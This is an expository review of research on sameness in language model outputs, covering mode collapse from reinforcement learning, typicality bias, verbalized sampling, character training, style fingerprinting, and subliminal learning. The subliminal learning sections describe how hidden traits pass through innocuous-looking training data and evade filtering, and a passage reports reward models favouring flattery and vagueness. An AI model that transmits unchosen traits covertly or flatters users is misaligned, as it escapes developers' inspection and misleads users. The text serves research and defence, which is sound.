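In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 replies. One user may be happy with a river, but if 30 students in a class each ask for a metaphor, about 24 of them will get a river at that rate.

*Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study, reported two clusters of time metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the study and found its evidence weaker than it looked. In a set of replies that the original team shared with them, 90.2% mentioned a river, only 3.3% mentioned weaving, and the others used many rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

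The original study compared pairs of replies to the same request with pairs of replies to unrelated requests, which have little in common. A fairer comparison uses replies to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity, so two replies can score high without sharing an idea. The original study's pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some real sameness still needs explaining. Neither team collected human answers to the same requests, so their results don't show whether people would repeat each other less.

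*Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews several other studies that do include a human comparison. In one, ChatGPT made individual stories more creative but more alike as a group. In another, people who brainstormed with a language model produced less varied ideas than people who worked without one.

Each writer can therefore benefit while the group loses variety. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) uses these incentives to explain why sameness may spread even where people know its drawbacks. Spreading users across several companies' models didn't restore the lost variety. *IDEAFix* (2026) also found that different companies' models proposed similar ideas, mostly digital and technological ones, even with prompts that made individual ideas more unusual.

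Conversation between models can narrow the range of opinions further. In the simulations in *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), the variance of agents' opinions fell over ten rounds by an average of 44% when they worked alone and by 70% to 86% when they worked in groups, depending on who was connected to whom. People's opinions also converge through discussion, but anyone who counts ten such agents as ten independent opinions will overestimate how much their agreement means.

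Repetition is easy to count in fiction. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied 44,782 stories from 20 models and found that names such as Elara and Elias kept recurring. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from a model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about the rate expected if the model chose evenly from 14 names.

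The answers that disappear may also matter more to some people than to others. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and the nurse was by default a woman in a relationship with a man. Each story is acceptable, but a reader who asks for many of them will rarely get one about a male nurse or a same-sex couple.

### Simulated people and training data

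Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents. Any single answer may be plausible, but the researcher needs the answers to occur in the right proportions. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. A model that always names the more popular dish doesn't show whether customers are split 90 to 10 or 55 to 45.

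Developers also use models to write training examples for other models, which learn little from near-duplicates. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 competition mathematics questions each, then trained three small models on the questions and worked solutions. Training on questions from an ordinary prompt lowered the small models' average score on three mathematics tests from 32.8% to 30.6%.

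### How training settles ties

Once a model has learned to write from existing text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. To keep the model from drifting too far, they often subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence from an earlier version, the reference model. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

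Here π(y) is the trained model's probability of answer y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence uses natural logarithms.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where r(y) is the reward, must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives

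π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

If two answers have the same reward, the exponential multiplies both by the same amount, and their proportions don't change.

But human raters may not reward equally good answers equally. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read. Zhang and colleagues propose that this produces a typicality bias, a preference for familiar text among answers of equal quality. They use the reference model's probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

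r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. When this reward goes into the previous formula, the second term contributes exp(α ln π_ref(y)/β), which equals π_ref(y) to the power α/β. Multiplying by the π_ref(y) already there gives

π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Equally good answers have the same r_true, so their relative probabilities depend only on π_ref(y)^γ. If α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and answers that were already more likely gain probability relative to the others.

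Suppose a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, and the reference model outputs "red" 60% of the time and "green" 40%. With α = 0.57 and, for illustration, β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. Since 0.6^6.7 is about 15 times 0.4^6.7, the trained model outputs "red" about 94% of the time and "green" 6%. Sampling this choice from the reference model at a temperature of 0.15 would have the same effect. The entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.34, while the slack is still 1 bit.

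### Testing for typicality bias

The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated replies separately for correctness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. They tested whether the reply to which a base model (one without the later training) assigned a higher probability was also more likely to get the higher helpfulness rating. It was, with an estimated α of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. A fairly typical reply (one standard deviation above the average difference) was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to get the higher rating than a fairly untypical one (one standard deviation below).

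Equally correct replies can still differ in quality. A clear reply might be both more probable and more helpful than a muddled one with the same facts, so part of the estimated α could reflect a real difference in quality. In four other preference datasets, the preferred reply was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but those comparisons didn't match the replies for correctness.

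The size of the effect is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. For a one-token answer such as "red", the average equals the total. But if raters respond to the average, then in 100-token replies the bias adds only 0.57/100 for each unit of total log-probability. With β = 0.1, γ would then be 1.057, and a 60–40 split between two such replies would become 61–39. The HelpSteer result is better evidence that the bias exists than that it causes collapse as severe as in the rainbow example.

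### When the rewards are exactly equal

Tasks with an automatic check, such as mathematics problems, don't involve raters. Every right answer gets 1 and every wrong one gets 0, so many solutions tie exactly. The outcome then depends on whether training includes the KL penalty.

With the penalty, the tied answers keep their original proportions at the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that this holds for any β. If "red" rises above its original share relative to "green", the penalty on "red" grows and pushes it back. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves the same for a simple reinforcement learning algorithm, if it converges. The penalty preserves existing variety but doesn't add any, so a correct solution that was rare before training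 remains rare relative to the common ones. *SAGE* (2026) describes this as systematic neglect of unusual solutions that may represent different ways of reasoning.

Even a tiny difference in reward can break the tie. Under the standard formula for turning preferences into rewards, a 51–49 preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.04. If the reference model is evenly split, training with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 turns that gap into a 60–40 split, and β = 0.01 turns it into 98–2. Xiao and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy is to give the preferred answer every time. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty leaves every answer some probability and concludes that it prevents mode collapse, but that probability can be too small for anyone to see the answer.

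If training only maximises the average reward, a model can collapse even when the rewards are exactly equal. Always saying "red" earns as much as alternating between "red" and "green", so the objective gives no reason to keep both. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a small lead grows. For two answers i and j with probabilities p_i and p_j, an idealised version of training changes their ratio at the rate

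d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose the model says "red" 45% of the time, "green" 30%, and "brown", which isn't in the rainbow, 25%. The average reward is 0.75, so "red" and "green" both have a = 0.25. But the push on "red" is 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.11 and the push on "green" is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075. "Red" gets the larger push only because the model already says it more often, and the larger push increases its lead.

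This push weakens as "brown" disappears, because the right answers are then hardly better than average. Chance can continue the process. In the simplest algorithm, each rewarded sample makes the same answer more likely next time. If only "red" and "green" are left, the changes cancel on average, but in a particular run a few extra reds make further reds more likely. Once "green" is rare, the model seldom produces it, so training seldom reinforces it. Dang and colleagues prove that, with several equally good options, one bad one and small enough training steps, the model eventually settles on a single good option.

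Each mechanism has a proposed remedy. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the answer's current share of the samples. In the example, a "red" then gets a reward of 1/0.45 ≈ 2.2 and a "green" gets 1/0.30 ≈ 3.3, which cancels the advantage of being common. GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty but raise the rewards of good answers that the reference model seldom gives. If the reference model gives "red" 60% of the time and "green" 40%, and β = 0.1, adding 0.04 to the reward for "green" makes the two equally likely.

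### Exploration in training

Variety among right solutions is useful even if the user wants only one, because a developer can sample many attempts and keep one that passes a check. Suppose one model solves each of two problems in half its attempts, while another always solves the first problem and never solves the second. Both models are right 50% of the time on average with a single attempt at each problem. With four attempts at each, the first model solves 94% of the problems on average, and the second model still solves 50%.

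Training often moves models towards the second pattern. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on school mathematics. Its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, but its success rate over many attempts peaked early and then fell, as it began writing nearly the same solution every time. Averaging the weights of an early and a late version improved both measures. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say the same pattern is common in reinforcement learning with automatic checks.

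A model that has stopped trying alternatives also has less to learn from, since reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that models trained with five common methods, two of which penalized moving away from the reference model, improved for a while and then abruptly lost accuracy. When prompted to use different approaches, the models could no longer use some of them. Huang and colleagues argue that training concentrates probability on one approach, while a varied set of problems requires several.

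To prevent this, they had another model suggest several solution methods for each problem and made the model in training attempt all of them. An extra term in the objective kept any one method from dominating. This approach beat the other training methods by up to 13.4 percentage points on Qwen models and 11.5 on Phi models. Some of the gain may have come from the quality of the suggestions rather than their variety, although the models received no suggestions during testing.

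### Asking for answers with their probabilities

The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the temperature, but this also brings back bad answers. In the rainbow example, a temperature of 6.7 would restore the 60–40 split. But suppose a good answer and one whose true reward is 1 point lower were equally likely before training. After training, the worse answer is about 22,000 times less likely than the good one, but at that temperature it would be only 4.4 times less likely.

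Verbalized sampling, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, changes the prompt instead. The user asks for five jokes about coffee rather than one, each with its probability, and can then pick one at random. The explanation is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any prompt, and the typical reply to a request for a distribution of jokes contains several jokes. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, the probabilities it gave were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text, whereas ordinary requests kept producing California and Texas.

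In creative writing, the method increased diversity, measured by differences in meaning, to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level with ordinary prompts. Human raters also compared pairs of outputs on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Several in a list | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
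| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Simply asking for a list gave most of the improvement for jokes, but only a little for poems and almost none for stories.

Zhang and colleagues also followed the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, through its training stages. On poems, the base model had a diversity score of 45.4%. After training on human preferences, ordinary prompts scored 10.8%, which is 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling retained 66.8% of it. Much of the variety was therefore still in the model, but ordinary prompts didn't bring it out. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that changing the prompt reliably increased diversity, which contradicts the original *Artificial Hivemind* study's conclusion that the problem called for changes in training.

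Verbalized sampling also helped in the other uses. Its best version raised the average score of the small models trained on synthetic mathematics questions to 37.5%. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, the method brought the distribution of donations closer to that of real people. However, it takes more computation, and less capable models sometimes write worse answers when they have to produce several at once.

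Verbalized sampling handles each request separately, so it can't take into account how often a name has appeared in other stories. Mozo Quesada and colleagues added a running count of the names used. Their system has the model write a story with blanks for the names and propose several sets of names with probabilities, then favours sets whose names have seldom appeared before. The chance that two characters share a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, the same as if each name were picked evenly from 250. Verbalized sampling with blanks accounted for most of that improvement. Banning the most common names was much less effective, because the models began to overuse others and invented more names that no real person has.

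### When models are too varied

Adding variety to a model's answers can make them more varied than people's. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares how often two answers from a model match with how often two people's answers match. If 90% of customers prefer the vegan dish, two random customers agree 82% of the time. A model that always says "vegan" is too uniform, because its answers agree 100% of the time, which is 1.22 times the human rate. A model that chooses evenly between the two dishes is too varied, because its answers agree only 50% of the time, or 0.61 times the human rate.

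On three large opinion surveys, three of the four small models tested were too uniform, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. For computer programs, compared by structural similarity, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers. All four models had already been trained to follow instructions, so such training evidently doesn't always make a model too uniform. Further training on human answers moved the ratios towards 1, from above and below.

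In a separate experiment with artificial languages, small models that had seen too little data erred in either direction, depending on the model and the language. Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap in matching rates must shrink to zero as the model's distribution approaches the human one. However, equal matching rates don't guarantee equal distributions. A model that picks the meat dish 90% of the time has the same 82% matching rate as the customers, even though they prefer the other dish.

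### When sameness is better

When a question has only one right answer, a model has no equally good answers to choose among at random. The narrowing that Dang and colleagues observed was an improvement for someone who sees only one attempt at a mathematics problem, because the model was right more often.

Developers also want uniform behaviour where safety depends on it. Rios-Sialer argues that loss of diversity is itself a safety problem, but notes that companies deliberately train models towards responses they consider safe, which can accidentally narrow other behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time, independently on each attempt, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting the answer at least once.

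## The case for a consistent style and character

Developers often want a model to make the same choices in every conversation. Two wordings that are equally good within one reply can still differ in value to someone who reads hundreds. For example, someone who reads a single weather forecast doesn't mind whether it calls rain "likely" or "probable". But if an assistant always writes "likely" for a chance of about 60% and "probable" for about 80%, a regular user can learn the difference and use it to plan, which they couldn't do if the assistant chose between the words at random.

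Developers argue for a recognisable character because it provides this kind of predictability and because users trust a familiar voice. In a course lecture, Lambert (2026) describes the goal as "a stable base persona underneath every conversation". Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Character Training* that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI train a character partly to make their assistants more engaging. The companies also hope that traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness will help an assistant handle unforeseen difficulties and users with different values.

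Maiya and colleagues also cite research in which an assistant's character affected people's judgments of its intelligence, sometimes more than its accuracy did. This gives companies a commercial reason to work on character, but a pleasant voice can also lead people to trust an assistant more than its accuracy justifies.

### How a style uses entropy

A style is a steady preference among equally good wordings. Suppose a developer trains a model to use each of the words "shop", "closes", "stays" and "until" 90% of the time in the shop reply. The slack is still 4 bits, but the entropy of each choice falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the whole reply has 1.88 bits of entropy.

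The lost entropy makes the style recognisable. An observer comparing this model with a writer who has no preferences gains an average of 0.53 bits of evidence from each choice, equal to the entropy that the preference removed. After 20 choices, the odds in favour of the model typically reach about 1,600 to 1. Anyone can learn the style by reading enough of it, without the key that a watermark detector needs.

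### Training a character

Maiya and colleagues published a three-stage method. First, a person writes a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous assistant includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". The team wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones, and used them to train small versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma.

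In the second stage, distillation, a larger model is given the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character, while the model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. Training then raises the probability of the larger model's answers relative to the other model's.

In the third stage, introspection, the model writes 10,000 descriptions of itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and generates 2,000 conversations in which it plays both sides. Further training on this text is meant to fill in details that ten statements can't cover.

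The results mostly concern the models' manner. When asked where to buy steroids, all three versions declined to name a supplier. The original Llama wrote "I can't help with that," the loving version gently suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic one joked that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

To test how firmly the character held, Maiya and colleagues had the original model write a first answer in its usual voice. A trained model then responded to "Tell me more". A separate classifier guessed which of the 11 characters had written the second answer, and the table gives its F1 score. The last column shows how often a judge model rated the fully trained model's answers as more coherent than those of the original model with the constitution in its prompt.

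| Model | In character after distillation | In character after all stages | Preferred to prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 57% |

The trained characters also persisted better than prompted ones when the model was instructed to stop role-playing. The coherence figures are weaker evidence, because the model that judged coherence had also written the in-character answers used for distillation. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may make the evaluation circular.

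Another of their tests shows how a character narrows a model's choices. They repeatedly told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without naming its choice, and a judge inferred the choice from the reply. They used 25,000 of these choices to rank about 150 traits. Before training, the rankings of the three models, which came from different companies, had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving constitution, the correlation was 0.87 and each model's preferences were stronger.

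Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training leaves general ability intact except in the harmful character, but in their own results, two benign characters lowered Qwen's score on a truthfulness test by about 7 points and raised its score on a common-sense reasoning test by more than 10. *Side Effects of Character Training* examines the problem more systematically by testing each trained model against every constitution, not just its own. Most models acquired the values their developers intended.

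### Recognising a model by its style

Models have recognisable styles whether or not anyone wrote a constitution for them. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

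Identifying one of five models takes only 2.3 bits of information, and the classifier could draw them from a whole reply. Near-perfect accuracy therefore doesn't mean that style takes up much of the freedom in a text.

To find out what the style consists of, Sun and colleagues altered the replies and trained a new classifier on each altered version. They used GPT-4o mini for the rewriting.

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
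|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Punctuation removed and words shuffled | 88.9% |
| Punctuation removed and letters shuffled | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with all words replaced | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is a strong clue to which model wrote a text. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude tended to write "according to the text". Lambert mentions removing phrases like "Certainly" from training data as a routine part of character training.

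The classifier's accuracy on paraphrases and translations suggests that the models' replies also differ in content. Sun and colleagues describe GPT-4o's replies as detailed and Claude's as concise, a difference that a faithful translation preserves. Some of the accuracy could still come from wording or layout that the rewriter copied. Summaries remove much more of both, yet the classifier's accuracy on them was still almost three times chance.

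The sampler contributes little to a model's style. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart replies that one model wrote at five temperatures, it was right only 37.9% of the time. The style lies mainly in the model's probabilities, which is why it can pass to another model through training data. Sun and colleagues trained one Qwen base model on Llama's replies and another on Gemma's, and a classifier could tell the two apart 98.9% of the time. Training two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues made them harder to tell apart, lowering a classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

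In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found even clearer signatures in image captions. Four models described the same 10,000 pictures, and a classifier identified the source of a caption with 99.5% accuracy. The models emphasized different details. For example, Claude often mentioned lighting, and Gemini often mentioned the camera angle. In tests with three of the models, accuracy stayed above 90% after paraphrasing, and was 92.9% when the classifier saw only a list of keywords from each caption.

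Tao and colleagues then gave the captions to image generators and trained another classifier to identify each caption's author from the resulting image. It was right at most 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The image generators evidently left out many of the details that distinguished the captions.

### Styles that nobody planned

Reward models can also create a style by accident for reasons other than raters' typicality bias. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user's opinions, and vagueness.

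The experiment required pairs of answers that differed in one feature and as little else as possible. A language model first rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration. Comparing the two rewrites avoids mistaking the general effects of rewriting for effects of the feature. Three people, four reward models and three general-purpose models judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

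The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and their choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4%. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. They disagreed least about lists, around 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. General-purpose models chose the flattering answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time.

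Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, human raters chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The raters may have had other reasons for their choices, since an expert's answer can contain jargon and also be correct, but a reward model trained only on those choices can still learn to reward the jargon.

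Training would magnify even this slight preference, as in the earlier 51–49 example. At β = 0.1, a model that had used jargon half the time would end up using it about 85% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost, but the reward models still disagreed with people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%.

An unplanned style is as consistent as a planned one, so it is equally predictable for users. But vagueness and flattery can make an answer worse, so a model with these habits may be choosing a worse wording instead of one of several equally good ones.

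### Learning a preference from lists of numbers

A model can pass some of its traits to another model through text that seems unrelated to them, which researchers call subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the experiment that made it known. Researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out any mention of the trait and trained a student, a copy of the same original model, on the lists. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

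Many different lists of numbers can be equally good outputs. In a typical version of the task, the teacher appends up to ten numbers of at most three digits each, and any numbers will do. There are 1,000¹⁰ ways to choose ten numbers between 0 and 999 in order, so the choice can carry almost 100 bits of information.

A simplified example shows how numbers with so little meaning can carry a preference. Suppose a dial inside the model makes it more likely to name owls and, by an accident of its first training, also raises the share of 8s among its digits from 10% to 11%. Each digit provides only about 0.0008 bits of evidence about the dial's position, far too little to notice in a single list. But 10,000 lists of ten three-digit numbers contain 300,000 digits, which together provide more than 200 bits. A student model can learn to imitate the digits by turning the same dial, which also makes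 it name owls more often.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found something much like this dial in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The team measured the average change in the teacher's activations when its prompt included the preference. This change is called a steering vector because adding it to an ordinary model's activations steers the model towards the trait.

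Students learned almost none of the preference from the lists of a teacher that kept its prompt but had the vector removed. They did learn it when the teacher had the vector added in place of the prompt. These students' activations had shifted in nearly the same direction as the vector, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the learned behaviour.

The vector also helps predict which preferences will transfer. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and students didn't learn any of those preferences.

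### Which tokens carry the trait

Two teacher models with different favourite animals write almost the same lists if they always choose the most likely token. The few positions where they would choose different tokens are called divergence tokens. If a cat-loving teacher would continue a list with 571 and a dog-loving teacher with 572, the last digit reflects the trait.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* that divergence tokens make up about 10% of the data, and that masking them, so that the student still reads them but doesn't learn to predict them, largely suppresses the transfer. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training on the divergence tokens alone preserves the transfer. It also measured how much more likely each token was under a biased prompt than under a neutral one. In lists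 from an owl-loving teacher, five tokens per list accounted for 67% of the total difference.

Weckbecker and colleagues tested the idea on three models with three animals each. They trained some students only on divergence tokens and others on an equally small share of the remaining tokens. The gap between the two groups was usually larger than with any other method they tried for identifying the responsible tokens. One of those methods, which estimates each token's influence on the student from the training calculations, came close in some cases. When the preference was for dogs, training on the 10% of tokens this method ranked highest had the same effect as training on the whole dataset. That 10% included only about a fifth of the divergence tokens, so many divergence tokens probably contribute little.

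Masking is hard to use as a safeguard. To find the divergence tokens, Weckbecker and colleagues needed several other teachers with different favourite animals. A company that doesn't know which trait to look for wouldn't know which teachers to compare. Removing whole lists worked less reliably than masking tokens, perhaps because the important tokens are scattered across many lists.

Banning the tokens that reveal a trait may only make the trait show up elsewhere. In *A balloon effect*, Kim and Choi (2026) found the character that a teacher model overused most at a particular position, banned it there, and had the teacher write again. A new overused character appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts. When they banned all digits, a teacher prompted to love snails wrote "Snail" repeatedly. When they banned the animal's name,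 it wrote "snai", and when they banned the name's first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo".

However, a student doesn't learn everything that remains visible. Kim and Choi compared a teacher that loved ravens with one that loved snails. Their broadest ban left the two teachers' character frequencies 81% as different as before, but it cut the measured transfer to a quarter of its previous level. While the teacher produced ordinary numbers, they also altered the small part of the network that writes the trait into the output, and this halved the transfer.

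### When a trait fails to transfer

In the dial example, the link between owls and 8s is an accident of one model's training. Another model might link owls to 3s, or to no digit at all, so learning to write more 8s wouldn't make it name owls. Blank and colleagues tested whether a model's own steering vector for a trait helped it predict text from another model with the same trait. OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's number lists.

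In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found weak transfer through number lists between different base models. Transfer is easier through the teacher's answers to ordinary questions, an effect called phantom transfer. Later research suggests that those answers still contain faint clues to the preference, which a reader or another model can often spot. If so, the student may be learning partly from the meaning of the answers, which a different base model can also do.

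Transfer also depends on how the student is trained. Many experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. The rank limits how many independent directions of change the add-on can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that the transfer was a side effect of LoRA.

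Feng and colleagues showed that this conclusion was wrong. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the most. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats as its favourite 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained by adjusting all its weights. With 500,000 lists, adjusting all the weights also produced a strong preference for cats. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting a student, or giving it more examples than it can easily memorise, pushes it towards a simple solution, and that adopting the teacher's preference is a simple way to reproduce the teacher's numbers.

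Nief and colleagues also found that a student can learn its teacher's preference mainly for the context in which it trained. They trained a student on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves, with a system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that called the student ChatGPT. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers about favourite animals when the same system prompt was present, 13% with no system prompt, and 1% with one that called it Qwen.

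### Traits carried by faithful paraphrases

Ordinary text offers fewer arbitrary choices than a list of numbers, because the words have to mean something. Gisler and colleagues tested whether a model could still pass on a trait through its wording when the meaning was fixed. They had Claude write 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as one about how microscopes magnify small objects. They then prompted the teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal. It paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning.

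A second model then scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1, and the team discarded everything that scored 0.95 or less. They also removed refusals, comments about the task, odd characters and any words from a list associated with the animal. To check the filter, they had a third model rescore samples from the dolphin and eagle experiments, and it rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases that had passed.

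Each student was another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 paraphrases. For comparison, Gisler and colleagues trained students on paraphrases produced the same way by a teacher with no favourite animal. They then asked every student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each. The table gives the difference in how often the two kinds of student named the animal.

| Animal | Neutral sentences | Sentences disparaging the animal |
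|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

The effects for dolphins and eagles are clear. The result for wolves is weaker evidence than its p-value of 0.026 suggests, because it was one of five tests. Owls showed no significant effect here, although they showed a large one with number lists.

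In the second column, the teacher paraphrased insults to its favourite animal, such as a sentence calling dolphins "vicious bullies". Gisler and colleagues generated 50 paraphrases of each sentence because more of them failed the filter. Training on the insults increased students' preference for dolphins and eagles about as much as training on sentences about microscopes and software did.

The checks found only seven softened or reversed sentences for dolphins (0.3% of the accepted paraphrases) and two for eagles (0.1%), so the teacher probably didn't bias the results by softening the insults. Reading so much about dolphins also doesn't seem to be enough to make students mention them more. Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults named dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the model before training, a difference that could easily be chance. For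 eagles the figures were 13.5% and 14.0%.

Only models judged faithfulness in this study, and they may have missed subtle differences in meaning that people would notice. The experiments used one small model as both teacher and student, and tested only its preferences among animals. Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector also explains transfer through paraphrases, which makes it less likely that the effect depends on leftover clues in the meaning.

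An earlier study found that paraphrasing suppresses subliminal learning, but its researchers paraphrased the task prompt, so the student saw a different request from the one the teacher had answered. That changes the context, and Nief and colleagues' experiment with system prompts shows how much a learned preference can depend on context. Gisler and colleagues instead kept the prompts the same and had the biased teacher write the paraphrases. Each paraphrase gave the teacher new choices of wording, and its preference could influence all of them. Anyone who uses paraphrasing as a defense therefore needs a paraphraser that doesn't have the unwanted trait.

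The same effect can help a developer who wants a consistent character. Maiya and colleagues cite subliminal learning as part of the reason for their introspection stage, in which the model trains on text it wrote in character. But a company that trains new models on an old model's text may also pass on traits it never chose, and inspecting the text may not reveal them. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the training data and testing that model directly. Training a trial student on the data is a less reliable check, because Feng and colleagues found that the same lists could have almost no effect on one student and a strong effect on another.

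## How much freedom today's models have

A watermark that gives one false alarm in a million needs about 20 bits of entropy. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, May 2026) reports that the average story from each of three small open models contained at least 650 bits, while one of those models' average answer to a coding task contained only about 23. The watermark would therefore leave plenty of entropy for other uses in a story, but very little in that model's average coding answer.

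### Estimating the branching factor

Computing a model's exact entropy would require the probability of every possible reply. Yang and colleagues instead sampled 50 replies to each prompt at temperature 1, choosing each token from only the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability. For short replies, they averaged the entropy at every position. For long replies, they averaged log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the token the model wrote. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25, the values are 1, 0.15 and 2 bits. Their average is 1.05 bits, a branching factor of 2.07. Three tokens are too few for a reliable estimate, but unusually likely and unlikely tokens mostly balance out within about 20 tokens.

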